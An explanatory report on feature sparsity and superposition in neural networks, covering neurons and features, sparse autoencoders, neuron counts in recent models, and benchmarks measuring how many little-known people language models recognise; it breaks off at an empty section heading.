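# Feature sparsity and the imbalance between features and neurons in neural networks

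## What are neurons, features and sparsity?

A neural network converts an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, the last of which produces a prediction. Researchers try to work out which properties of the input these numbers represent, such as whether a text is French, whether a photograph shows a dog's ear, or which chess player a name refers to. They call these properties features. Feature sparsity means that most features are absent from most inputs. A network that predicts text on every subject could use an enormous number of features, but each of its layers has only thousands or tens of thousands of neurons, the small units that do much of the computing.

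Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this imbalance "seems like it must be a central tension in neural network representations". The paper, from Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, supplied much of the field's vocabulary. If they are right, a network cannot give every feature its own neuron, and labelling neurons one at a time will not be enough to understand the network. Their evidence for the imbalance itself is brief and is mostly in a footnote about people who are not very famous.

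### Inside a transformer layer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Every layer adds to this vector as it passes through the network, so researchers call it the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens' vectors. The feed-forward block, which contains the neurons, then processes each token's vector separately.

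A simple neuron has a list of input weights, which picks out one direction in the residual stream. The neuron takes the dot product of the stream's vector with these weights, which gives a number that is large when the vector points in that direction. An activation function then transforms the number. The best-known one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its output vector by this activation and adds the product to the stream. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, gives the equivalent formula for a whole block, whose output is the sum, over all its neurons, of activation times output vector.

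Many recent models use gated neurons. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes each one as having two lists of input weights. The neuron takes the dot product of its input with each list, passes one result through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the output by the other dot product. Its activation can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Each gated neuron still produces one number, so neurons are counted the same way.

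People often confuse a model's width, the number of neurons in each feed-forward block, and the number of neurons in the whole model. "More features than neurons" therefore means little unless the writer specifies which neurons. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a width of 1,600, meaning that its residual stream holds 1,600 numbers per token. Each of its 48 layers has a feed-forward block with 6,400 neurons, for a total of 307,200. If one block carried 10,000 features, it would have more features than neurons, but the whole model would have about thirty neurons for each of those features.

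Neurons are special directions, unlike the axes of the residual stream, because ReLU acts on each neuron's input separately. Its effect therefore depends on the choice of axes. For example, ReLU turns the inputs (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, to about (1.41, 0), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes that is special in this way a privileged basis, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee that they will.

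Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream. Every component reads from it and writes to it through a matrix multiplication, so an engineer could rotate the whole stream and fold the opposite rotation into those matrices without changing the function the network computes. However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values in a typical layer of a trained model of width 1,280. When the researchers trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, the models performed as well as the original, and the extreme coordinates disappeared from the stream.

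They provisionally suspected Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update of each weight separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why. If you rotate a network's parameters, train it, and then undo the rotation, plain gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. So the residual stream's axes do become somewhat special in practice, apparently as a by-product of training that the network doesn't need.

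### What counts as a feature

There is no agreed definition, which is awkward for an argument that rests on counting features. Elhage and colleagues considered three.

By the broadest definition, a feature is any function of the input. "Cat plus car" and "cat minus car" are then features just as "cat" is, though they look like mixtures of features. This definition also leaves out what made people interested in features, which is that the same few properties seem to form repeatedly in different networks. The number of features would be infinite, so we would learn nothing from counting them.

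The next candidate definition limits features to properties that humans can understand. This fits the examples researchers had found, such as neurons that detect curves, but it excludes properties that a network uses and people have not discovered. If AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, relies on a chemical regularity that no chemist has described, it would be odd not to call that regularity a feature.

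Elhage and colleagues had another definition in mind, in which a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. It works well for curve detectors, which researchers have found as single neurons in many vision models above a certain size. It helps much less with a feature that researchers have seen only mixed with others in one neuron, such as the identity of a minor chess player, because the claim then concerns a larger network that may not exist.

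Later work has added meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions and components of circuits among the things that "feature" now refers to. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) uses a distinction from philosophy that removes some of the ambiguity, separating the content of a representation (the Golden Gate Bridge) from its vehicle (the neuron or direction in the model that stands for it). In this report, "feature" means the content, a property of the input that a network represents or could usefully represent, and "feature direction" means the vehicle. Counting the people a model can answer questions about therefore measures the number of contents, not the number of vehicles the model uses to represent them.

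### Features as directions

The usual hypothesis about vehicles is that they are directions. Treat the activations of a layer as a point in a space with one axis per number. In a linear representation, each feature *i* has a fixed direction *W*ᵢ in that space, and when features are present with values *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the layer's activation vector *h* is their weighted sum:

*h* = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + *x*₃*W*₃ + …

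If "French" has the direction (1, 0) and "mentions a dog" has the direction (0, 1), a French text with a strong dog theme might produce the activations (1, 2). In a well-known example from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Only the step from features to activations has to be linear, so the network may still use any amount of nonlinear computation to work out from raw text that somebody is a king.

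Elhage and colleagues expected networks to represent features linearly because most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step.

The 2022 definition conflated two claims, as Chris Olah, who co-wrote it, acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that features add up and scale as in the formula, and the second is that each feature is one-dimensional. The first can hold without the second. For example, a model might represent days of the week on a continuous curve, with "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Olah thinks the adding and scaling matter far more, and he is probably right for most purposes. But the second claim also matters for counting features, because the curve could be one feature with several dimensions, seven features, or infinitely many.

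### Sparse in which sense?

A feature is sparse if it is absent from most inputs. Write *p* for the probability that it is present. Most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, so the feature "refers to Martin Luther King" has a very small *p*. (Elhage and colleagues use the letter *S* for the probability that a feature is absent, so their *S* is 1 − *p*.)

Feature sparsity differs from weight sparsity, in which most of a network's connections are zero. A network could have either one without the other, because the number of connections doesn't determine how often features are present. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat training for sparse features and training for sparse weights as separate methods.

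The number of features present at once, usually written *k*, is easier to confuse with *p*. If a layer represents a million features and each is present with probability *p* = 1/100,000, then ten are present on average. With ten million equally rare features, the average is a hundred, so *k* grows tenfold while *p* stays the same. If features occur independently, *k* stays fairly close to its average. But real features often occur in groups, as when a report on a chess tournament names thirty players, and then their rarity across all texts is a poor guide to how many are present in that report.

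### Superposition, interference and polysemantic neurons

A space with *n* dimensions can have at most *n* directions at right angles to one another. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, which forces some of the feature directions to overlap. Elhage and colleagues also express this using a matrix *W* whose columns are the feature directions. The matrix *W*ᵀ*W* contains the overlaps between all pairs of directions, and the representation is in superposition if *W*ᵀ*W* has no inverse, which is always true when there are more directions than dimensions.

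The price of overlap is interference. Suppose that all directions have length one and that the network reads feature *i* by taking the dot product of the activations with *W*ᵢ. The reading is then

*x*ᵢ + the sum, over every other feature *j*, of *x*ⱼ(*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ).

The first term is the feature's true value, and the other terms are false signal from other features. If two features' directions overlap by 0.1 and only the second feature is present, with value 1, the measured value of the first is 0.1 instead of 0. Absent features add nothing to the sum, so sparsity leaves few nonzero terms.

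Assigning overlapping directions to features is easy, since even a flat sheet of paper has room for a thousand arrows pointing different ways. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore adopts a definition with a second condition: a single decoder, or procedure for reading the activations, must recover the value of every feature in the set to within a stated error. Under this definition, a complete claim about superposition must specify the kind of decoder and how accurately it recovers the features.

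A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, and a monosemantic neuron responds to one. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons (superposition), some of its neurons must be polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, although many people have inferred it from them. Shi and colleagues show why the inference fails, using an example with two features and two neurons.

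If the feature "French" points along the first neuron's axis, (1, 0), and "mentions a dog" points along the second's, (0, 1), each neuron is monosemantic. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees moves them to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). A French text now raises both neurons' activations, and a text about a dog lowers the first and raises the second. Both neurons have become polysemantic, and a researcher who looked at either one alone would find a confusing mixture of French and dogs. But the two directions are still at right angles, since their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Each feature can therefore be read without interference from the other, and rotating back restores the original arrangement exactly. There is no superposition, because the layer represents only two features in two dimensions.

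So a layer full of confusing neurons does not show that features outnumber neurons. To show that, someone has to find the directions.

The main tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its hidden layer is much wider than the layer under study, with one unit for each direction in a large learned set. For every activation vector, it switches on some units at varying strengths, then adds up the corresponding directions, weighted by those strengths, to rebuild the vector. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and limits the number of units in use, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each vector from a few directions. In one case that Anthropic reported in 2024, it had about 13 million features to draw on. Researchers then look at the inputs that switch on a unit and try to name what they have in common. Barez and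 colleagues point out that the technique comes from decades of earlier work on sparse coding. Much of what it might seem to discover is built into the method, because the autoencoder is trained to describe activations as sparse sums of many directions. The features it learns are therefore estimates of the network's features and need checking by other means.

### The argument from little-known people

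Elhage and colleagues assumed that features are sparse, that there are more useful features than neurons, and that features vary in importance, and they built these assumptions into the artificial data for their small experimental networks. A feature's importance is how much a network's loss (its measure of error) falls if the network represents the feature accurately. For a network that has to tell dog breeds apart, a detector for floppy ears is very useful, while another feature might improve the predictions only very slightly. Elhage and colleagues often imagine an endless supply of features whose importance falls towards zero. There would then always be more useful features than neurons, but a network would not necessarily represent them all, since it could ignore the least important.

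The footnote to the second assumption tries to close this gap. It first gives examples of features that might be useful. A vision model could benefit from one for every species and every manufactured object, and a language model from one for each person ever mentioned in writing. The footnote then points out that large language models "demonstrably do in fact know about people of very modest prominence", and that there are "presumably more such people than they have neurons". It adds that neuroscientists often use the same point against "grandmother neurons", hypothetical brain cells that each respond to a single person, and argues that the point is even stronger for artificial networks.

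The two adverbs express different degrees of confidence. Prompting a model in 2022 could easily confirm that it had information about some obscure people. The claim that these people outnumber the neurons is a guess, and the footnote gives no figure for either. The wording suggests all the neurons in the model, which is many more than superposition requires, because a single layer only needs more features than it has dimensions.

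The footnote's step from people to features also relies on an unstated assumption, that a model which knows about a person has a feature for that person. Elhage and colleagues give an example in their discussion of neuroscience that shows why this does not necessarily hold. Four shapes in four colours make sixteen objects. A network could represent them with sixteen features, one for each combination, such as a red triangle, or with eight, four for shape and four for colour.

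## Why would a model have more useful features than neurons?

Whether a network needs sixteen features or eight for its coloured shapes matters only if it is short of neurons. Elhage and colleagues believed that real networks are, and most of the figures needed to check this are now easy to find or estimate.

The argument that a model has more useful features than neurons rests on three premises. First, a great many distinctions would each lower the model's loss if it could draw them. Second, each distinction comes up often enough in the training data for the model to learn it. Third, the model has to represent each one separately instead of assembling it from a smaller set of shared attributes. Counts and word statistics are enough for a first test of the first two premises, but only experiments on the model's internals can show whether the third is true.

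### Neurons in real models

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 96 layers of 49,152 neurons each, about 4.7 million in all. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 126 layers of 53,248 neurons each, about 6.7 million in all.

The largest open models of 2026 use a different design, called a mixture of experts. Each layer has hundreds of small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them to process each token. Most designs add one or two shared experts that process every token.

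DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 384 routed experts and one shared expert in every layer, each with 3,072 neurons. That makes 1,182,720 neurons per layer and about 72 million in the model. Only seven experts per layer, with 21,504 neurons in total, process any one token.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is even bigger. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, 92 of the 93 layers have 896 routed experts and two shared ones, also with 3,072 neurons each. The remaining layer has an ordinary block with 33,792 neurons, a figure that the card omits but that appears in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a page that quotes the model's configuration file. The total is about 254 million neurons, not counting the separate network that processes images.

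| Model | Year | Width | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total | Neurons at work on one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1,600 | 48 | 6,400 | 307,200 | all |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 12,288 | 96 | 49,152 | 4.7 million | all |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 16,384 | 126 | 53,248 | 6.7 million | all |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 4,096 | 43 | 526,336 | 22.6 million | 0.6 million |
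| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 7,168 | 61 | 1,182,720 | 72.1 million | 1.3 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 7,168 | 93 | 2,758,656 (in 92 layers) | 253.8 million | 5.1 million |

Between GPT-2 XL and Kimi K3, the total number of neurons grew more than 800-fold, but the width of the residual stream grew less than fivefold. Kimi K3's residual stream is narrower than GPT-3's. The claim that features outnumber "neurons" is therefore much harder to defend for a 2026 model if "neurons" means the total number of neurons than if it means the width.

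Kimi K3's routed experts receive even fewer numbers than the model's width suggests. *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an engineering paper on running the model's feed-forward layers faster, describes the process. The router scores all 896 experts from the full vector of 7,168 numbers and picks sixteen. A matrix compresses the same vector to 3,584 numbers, and the chosen experts receive only this compressed version. Their outputs, also 3,584 numbers each, are added into a single vector, which another matrix expands to the full width. The shared experts skip the compression. So all the information that a layer's 2.75 million routed neurons receive about a token comes from 3,584 numbers, plus whatever the router's choice reveals, and their combined output is also limited to 3,584 numbers. Adding more experts does not widen these compressed vectors or the stream.

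### Candidate features

Databases and reference works give counts for several kinds of candidate feature, including the people and species in Elhage and colleagues' footnote. The open database Wikidata has entries for more than ten million people, and taxonomists have named about two million species. The online gazetteer GeoNames lists about twelve million places, and the Oxford English Dictionary covers more than 500,000 words and phrases. Nobody has a complete list of products, or of fixed phrases like "burden of proof" in all the languages a model is trained on.

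The four lists with known lengths have about 25 million entries in total. That is more than three thousand for each dimension of Kimi K3's stream and about nine for each neuron in one of its layers, but only one for every ten neurons in the whole model. Elhage and colleagues wrote of such candidates in a footnote that "already there seem more than any model has neurons". By this count, that is true of GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 but not of DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.

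In *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction to the field for mathematicians, Levine (2026) compares the "thousands of dimensions per layer" with the "millions of distinct concepts" that a network seems to know. This version of the puzzle has held up better because the growth of mixtures of experts doesn't affect it.

The model's own vocabulary also provides a list of properties, which we can count without surveying the outside world. According to SemiAnalysis, Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens. Each token has its own vector of 7,168 numbers, and the residual stream starts from that vector when the token comes up. So even before the first layer, there are about 23 properties of the form "the current token is *X*" for each dimension of the stream.

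The same thing happens at the model's output. To predict the next token, a transformer scores every token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the residual stream's final vector with that token's output vector. Kimi K3 thus computes 163,840 scores from 7,168 numbers. Related tokens can have similar vectors, so the model may not have a separate feature for each, but it still routinely has to distinguish far more things than it has dimensions, even without counting rare subjects such as obscure chess players.

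### The long tail

Lists of names only show how many things exist. To judge which would be useful, we need to know how often they come up.

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which an item's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, and the hundredth appears about a hundredth as often. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a similar pattern for facts on the web, where a small fraction occur very often and most occur rarely.

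Suppose that writers mention a million people in these proportions. The person at rank *r* then receives this share of all mentions:

1 / (*r* × *H*), where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 14.39.

Dividing by *H* makes the shares add up to one. For the first 10,000 people, the same sum is about 9.79, so they receive 9.79/14.39, or 68%, of the mentions. The other 990,000 receive 32%. The person at rank 100,000 receives about 7 mentions in every 10 million.

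A model that could recognize only the 10,000 most famous people would therefore miss nearly a third of all mentions, but adding any one person to its list would help little. Because a million people share a fixed number of mentions, nearly all of them must be mentioned rarely.

The artificial data in *Toy Models of Superposition* had a much thinner tail. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five dimensions to store twenty features, weighting each feature's errors 0.7 times as much as the previous feature's. The last fifteen features, which could not each have their own dimension, carried about 17% of the total weight, and the twentieth counted for about a thousandth as much as the first. Under Zipf's law, the twentieth item has a twentieth of the first one's frequency. If real features are closer to Zipf's law, a real network has more to gain from storing more features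 than it has dimensions than this toy network did.

All twenty features in the experiment were equally rare and differed only in importance. In real text, however, a little-known person is mentioned less often, which makes that person both rarer and less important to the average loss.

### What a rare feature is worth

A language model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. When a sentence is about to state a minor chess player's nationality, a model that hasn't learned about the player might give the right word a probability of 2%, for a loss of 3.9. A model that has learned about the player might give it 60%, which lowers the loss on that one token by 3.4, to 0.5.

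More general features may already provide most of this saving. If the player's surname is Petrosyan, a model that has only learned what Armenian surnames look like will guess "Armenian" without having read about him. Badhe and colleagues argue that, for rare facts, a model can often get a lower loss from a safe generic guess than from trying to name the true answer. Their example is a model that predicts that somebody born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. A feature for one person therefore helps only as far as it improves on predictions from the features for nationality, profession, period and so on. That improvement could be very small for people about whom writers say mostly predictable things.

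A rare feature also does little to lower the average loss because it is seldom useful. Suppose, for illustration, that predicting one token in 1,000 depends on knowledge of some particular person, and that having this knowledge always lowers the loss on that token by 3.4. Knowledge of the person at rank 100,000 then lowers the average loss by only about 2 billionths, but knowledge of all 990,000 people outside the top 10,000 lowers it by about 0.001, nearly half as much as knowledge of the top 10,000.

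I see little reason to doubt that an enormous number of distinctions would each help a model predict text slightly better. Almost any fact helps if some texts state it and it can't be inferred from the context. But a network with limited room shouldn't necessarily store them all, since it will usually have something more useful to store than facts about any particular obscure person.

### Learning from a few mentions

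DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. If one token in 1,000 mentions a person, that is 33 billion mentions. If those mentions follow Zipf's law across a million people, the person at rank 100,000 gets about 23,000 and the last person gets about 2,300. Across ten million people, roughly the number in Wikidata, the last person still gets about 200. Many of those mentions would be copies of the same few pages, so the model would see fewer distinct ones.

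Badhe and colleagues explain why even a few hundred mentions of a fact might not be enough for a model to learn it. Each training step adjusts the weights in the direction that would have lowered the loss on the latest batch of text, so the average push towards learning a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears. The pushes for a rare fact are far apart, and adjustments for more common material can overwrite them in between.

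Comparing the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* helps show whether a model lacks facts because its training data rarely mentions them or because it has too little room to store them. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash, which has 22.6 million neurons, on 32 trillion tokens, and used largely the same settings for V4-Pro. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the two models score almost the same before any fine-tuning, 88.7 and 90.1. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, V4-Flash scores 30.1 and V4-Pro 55.2. On FACTS Parametric, another test of facts recalled from memory, they score 33.9 and 62.6.

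Both models were trained on about the same amount of text, so the smaller one, V4-Flash, can't have failed mainly because the facts were mentioned too rarely. It probably ran out of capacity, although V4-Pro also does more computation on each token, and the scores come from DeepSeek's own tests. Either way, the text contained many facts that a model could learn but V4-Flash did not retain. Facts are not features, but we would expect this result if there were more useful distinctions than places to represent them.

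### How rare features are

The idea that features are rare is older than language models. For images, Elhage and colleagues cite *Sparse Coding with an Overcomplete Basis Set*, a 1997 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field. If you run a filter for edges at one angle over a photograph of a natural scene, its response is close to zero in most places and large in a few. Olshausen and Field trained a program to rebuild small patches of such photographs from as few learned patterns as possible. The learned patterns were short edges at various positions and angles, similar to those that cells in the brain's primary visual cortex respond to. The filter responses are better evidence that features are rare, because the program was designed to use few patterns.

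Features of the form "the current token is *X*" must be rare on average, because each position holds only one token. Exactly one of Kimi K3's 163,840 such features is present at a time, so their average *p* is about 6 in a million. Individual frequencies vary widely. "The" makes up about one word in twenty of ordinary English, while most words in a large dictionary turn up less than once in a million words. A feature for the 100,000th most mentioned person would be rarer still, with a *p* of about 7 in 10 billion if one token in 1,000 mentions anybody, though a model might keep the feature active throughout an article about that person.

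Sparse autoencoders seem to offer more direct evidence. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic trained three of them on a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million units. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on a token, which for the largest autoencoder is fewer than one in 100,000.

The small number of active units in a sparse autoencoder is weak evidence about the model's own features, since sparsity is part of the method. In OpenAI's 2024 work on GPT-4, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers chose the number of active units, *k*. For each token, the autoencoder kept the *k* strongest units and set the others to zero.

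Mathematicians have proved that a network's true feature directions can in principle be recovered from its activations if each activation is an exactly sparse sum of those directions and the features occur in well-spread combinations. Levine points out that real features don't meet the second condition because they occur together.

Autoencoders also learn features that are not rare, even though training discourages them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied these "dense" units, which are active on a large share of tokens, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). To test whether the training method was at fault, as many researchers had suspected, they removed the directions that the dense units covered from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If the method produced dense units regardless of the data, they should have reappeared. Few did, which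 suggests that the dense signals belong to the model.

Some of the dense units tracked a token's position in the text, and others carried information about its part of speech or the first letter of the next word. This is unsurprising, since every token has a position and nouns are common. Features for particular people, places and words are typically rare, but features for grammar or token position are much less often so. The long-tail argument allows for this, because it requires only that most features be rare. But dense features are present at the same time as nearly all other features, so a network can't store them on the assumption that they will seldom interfere.

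### What counts as one feature

A sceptic can object that all these counts depend on what we call a feature. A broad definition can easily inflate the number. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) lists four quantities, each far larger than the one before: the number of features active at one time, the number of neurons, the number of features, and the number of possible patterns of active features. With a million features and ten active at once, there are about 3 × 10⁵³ patterns. If every pattern counted as a feature, features would outnumber the neurons of any conceivable network, but the count would be as uninformative as one that included every function of the input.

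Describing features more broadly lowers the count just as easily. Ivanitskiy and colleagues recall a famous neuron in a human brain that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston and also to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. They treat this as a neuron that represents more than one concept. Somebody else could say that it represents a single feature, the cast of *Friends*, and its responses to those two women wouldn't show which description is right.

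Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would dedicate a neuron, but this definition doesn't produce a count either. They expect that even arbitrarily large models could keep a large fraction of their features in superposition. If features differ in importance, any particular feature should get its own neuron at some model size, but there may be no size at which all of them have one. So nobody can get the full list by building a bigger network and counting its neurons.

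The objection matters much less when we compare the number of features with the model's width. Kimi K3's residual stream has 7,168 dimensions, and any sensible count of the words, places and people in its training text is larger than that. It is still unclear whether the model represents them separately.

It takes 254 million features to outnumber all of Kimi K3's neurons. We could get that many from people alone if we counted everyone who has ever appeared in writing, including in parish registers and telephone directories. But on the earlier assumptions of Zipf's law, 33 trillion tokens and one mention per 1,000 tokens, the last person on a list of 254 million would be mentioned only six or seven times in the entire training text. This makes it less plausible that a model could learn everyone on such a long list.

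## How many little-known people do language models know about?

Probably no model has learned about all of the more than ten million people in Wikidata. To count the people a model knows, we have to define what it means to know someone, because a model can correctly guess many facts about people it has never come across. For example, it could guess from the surname that a chess player called Petrosyan is Armenian, or guess that an obscure Yorkshire cricketer was born in England. Correct answers like these are almost no evidence that the model knows the person.

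In this section, a model knows about a person if it can correctly state a fact about them that it could not have guessed from their name, their country or the most common answer. Such facts include a date of birth or the title of a minor paper, but usually not a nationality.

When a test does include guessable questions, we can correct for the guessing. Suppose that a model knows a share *k* of the people in a group and guesses right about the others with probability *g*. Its accuracy is then *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, which gives

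*k* = (*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

If guessing alone would get 50% of nationalities right, a model that gets 60% right has learned about only 20% of the people. For exact birth dates, the guessing rate *g* is close to zero, so accuracy needs almost no correction.

A model's failure to answer a question about a person is weaker evidence that it doesn't know about them than a correct answer is that it does. Badhe and colleagues note that fine-tuning with human feedback can teach a model to hedge or abstain on obscure questions, because the training penalizes wrong answers. A model may therefore have learned about a person and still decline to answer.

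### Two tests from 2023

Alex Mallen and colleagues introduced PopQA, an early large test of this kind, in their 2023 paper *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They generated about 14,000 questions from Wikidata, such as what a person's occupation is or where they were born, and measured popularity by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Models did far better on popular subjects, and increasing model size mostly improved results on those subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters (the trained numbers that make up a network) got about 15% right, and a much larger version of GPT-3 got about 19%. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since "politician" is a fairly safe answer to a question about somebody's occupation.

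In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted, for each question, the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of a set of trivia questions right when there were ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. They also retrained a smaller model without some of these documents, and it did worse on the affected questions. This suggests that the documents themselves matter, though popular subjects might also be easier for other reasons.

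Models of that generation knew about some very little-known people, as Elhage and colleagues had written, but they failed most questions about little-known subjects.

### Researchers with few citations

Today's models are much larger, and the tests have become harder. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 201 models 1,400 short factual questions. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 using six reference models, from a version of Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs in tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Tier 7 contains questions that none of the six answered correctly.

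Of the 1,400 questions, 345 are about computer scientists. The model has to name the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author associated with their work. The prompt invites it to answer that it doesn't know. A second model checks the answer against a file on that researcher. An answer gets full marks if both parts are correct and half marks if only the subfield is.

Requiring evidence makes this a much better test of whether a model knows somebody than asking about nationality. A model can still get the half mark by guessing. Computer security is the subfield of 62 of the 345 researchers, so a model that always gave that answer would average about 9%.

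Li compared the results with each researcher's citation count, averaging over 140 models of very different sizes:

| Citations | Researchers | Average recognition | Share recognised by most models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 36 | 7% | 0% |
| 100–499 | 78 | 16% | 10% |
| 500–999 | 47 | 24% | 19% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 111 | 38% | 37% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 41 | 52% | 61% |
| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59% | 69% |

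Recognition in the lowest band is no better than guessing could achieve. The strongest models would do better than these averages, but Li concludes that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters cannot reliably identify a researcher with 10 to 50 citations.

That conclusion is plausible but is based on few people. Only 36 of the researchers have fewer than 100 citations. Li drew the candidates for tier 7 from researchers with 10 to 50 citations, but the median in the finished tier is 325.

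Citations are also a poor measure of how often people write about somebody. Together with a related index of academic output, they explain only about 35% of the variation in recognition. Every model recognised Tri Dao, who has about 3,000 citations and created FlashAttention, widely used software for running transformers. Only 18% of models recognised the database researcher Dan Suciu, who has 24,000. After controlling for citations, the recognition rate was 22.6% for researchers with common East Asian names and 44.6% for those with unusual names. For some of the "highly cited" people whom models failed to recognise, the citation database had mistakenly included the work of namesakes in chemistry or medicine.

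Li suggests that a model's recall of a fact depends more on how many documents link that fact to the name than on general prominence. This fits what Kandpal's group found. It also means that a model can recall a person's name and field but little else. For well-known institutions and places, for instance, models recalled names much better than founding years, because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't include the year it opened.

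### Larger models know more

Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, average accuracy over the seven tiers rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. This linear relation between accuracy and the logarithm of size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy between models. Kandpal found the same pattern for rare facts within the BLOOM family.

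A tenfold increase in model size adds between 22 and 30 points in tiers 3, 4 and 5, where the smallest models score low and the largest score high, but only about 8 points in tier 6 and 2 in tier 7. In tier 6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 16.5% when answering directly and 46.4% when allowed to reason first, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. In tier 7, the median was about 8% and the best models scored between 22% and 28%.

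Even these tier 7 scores probably overstate what the models know. Li attributes part of them to lucky or partly informed guesses and found nine questions that were too easy for the tier. On another question, about which country Tadekho Hill is in, a model might guess the correct answer, Canada, because Canada has a lot of hills.

In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while the number active on one token explained 41%. Active counts vary less from model to model, which by itself makes them a weaker predictor. But the result makes sense if different experts store different facts, and DeepSeek's own scores for its two V4 models also support it. These models have so many neurons that it is hard for features to outnumber them, and those neurons also seem to help the models know about more people.

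Newer models did not know detectably more than older ones of the same size. Li fitted accuracy against both size and release date, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, accuracy rose by an estimated 0.1 percentage points or so a month, too little to distinguish from zero. Scores on reasoning tests rose much faster. A small modern model may therefore solve harder problems than a large old one but still know about fewer people.

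Outside readers of an earlier version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that its program did not score the tiers as the paper described, and that the paper's estimates of the sizes of closed models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. The revised version removes the penalty. It also leaves out 89 questions, mostly because a researcher shared a name with someone else or a label fitted more than one thing.

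The relation between size and accuracy held after these corrections, as did the finding about release dates. The size estimates held only as rough ranges, from about a third of the central figure to three times it. An earlier claim that every model scored close to zero in tier 7 did not hold, because it came from subtracting wrong guesses from right answers. The broad pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any one model's score. Li also discloses that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the author's direction.

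Current models did better on a second recent test. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) took web pages that a standard quality filter would discard and looked for facts on which two pages disagreed. They made 1,094 questions from these disagreements, after confirming that independent sources supported both answers. The three strongest of the 32 models failed to give either answer only 2% to 3% of the time. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the failure rate fell from 81% at 2 billion parameters to 8.5% at 397 billion.

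But a rarely stated fact can be about a well-known person. One of the paper's examples is a disagreement over whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. Questions with two acceptable answers are also easier to get partly right, and many of the questions aren't about people. The results show that large models retain a lot of unusual detail, but not how many obscure people a model knows about.

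### Asking a model for everyone it knows

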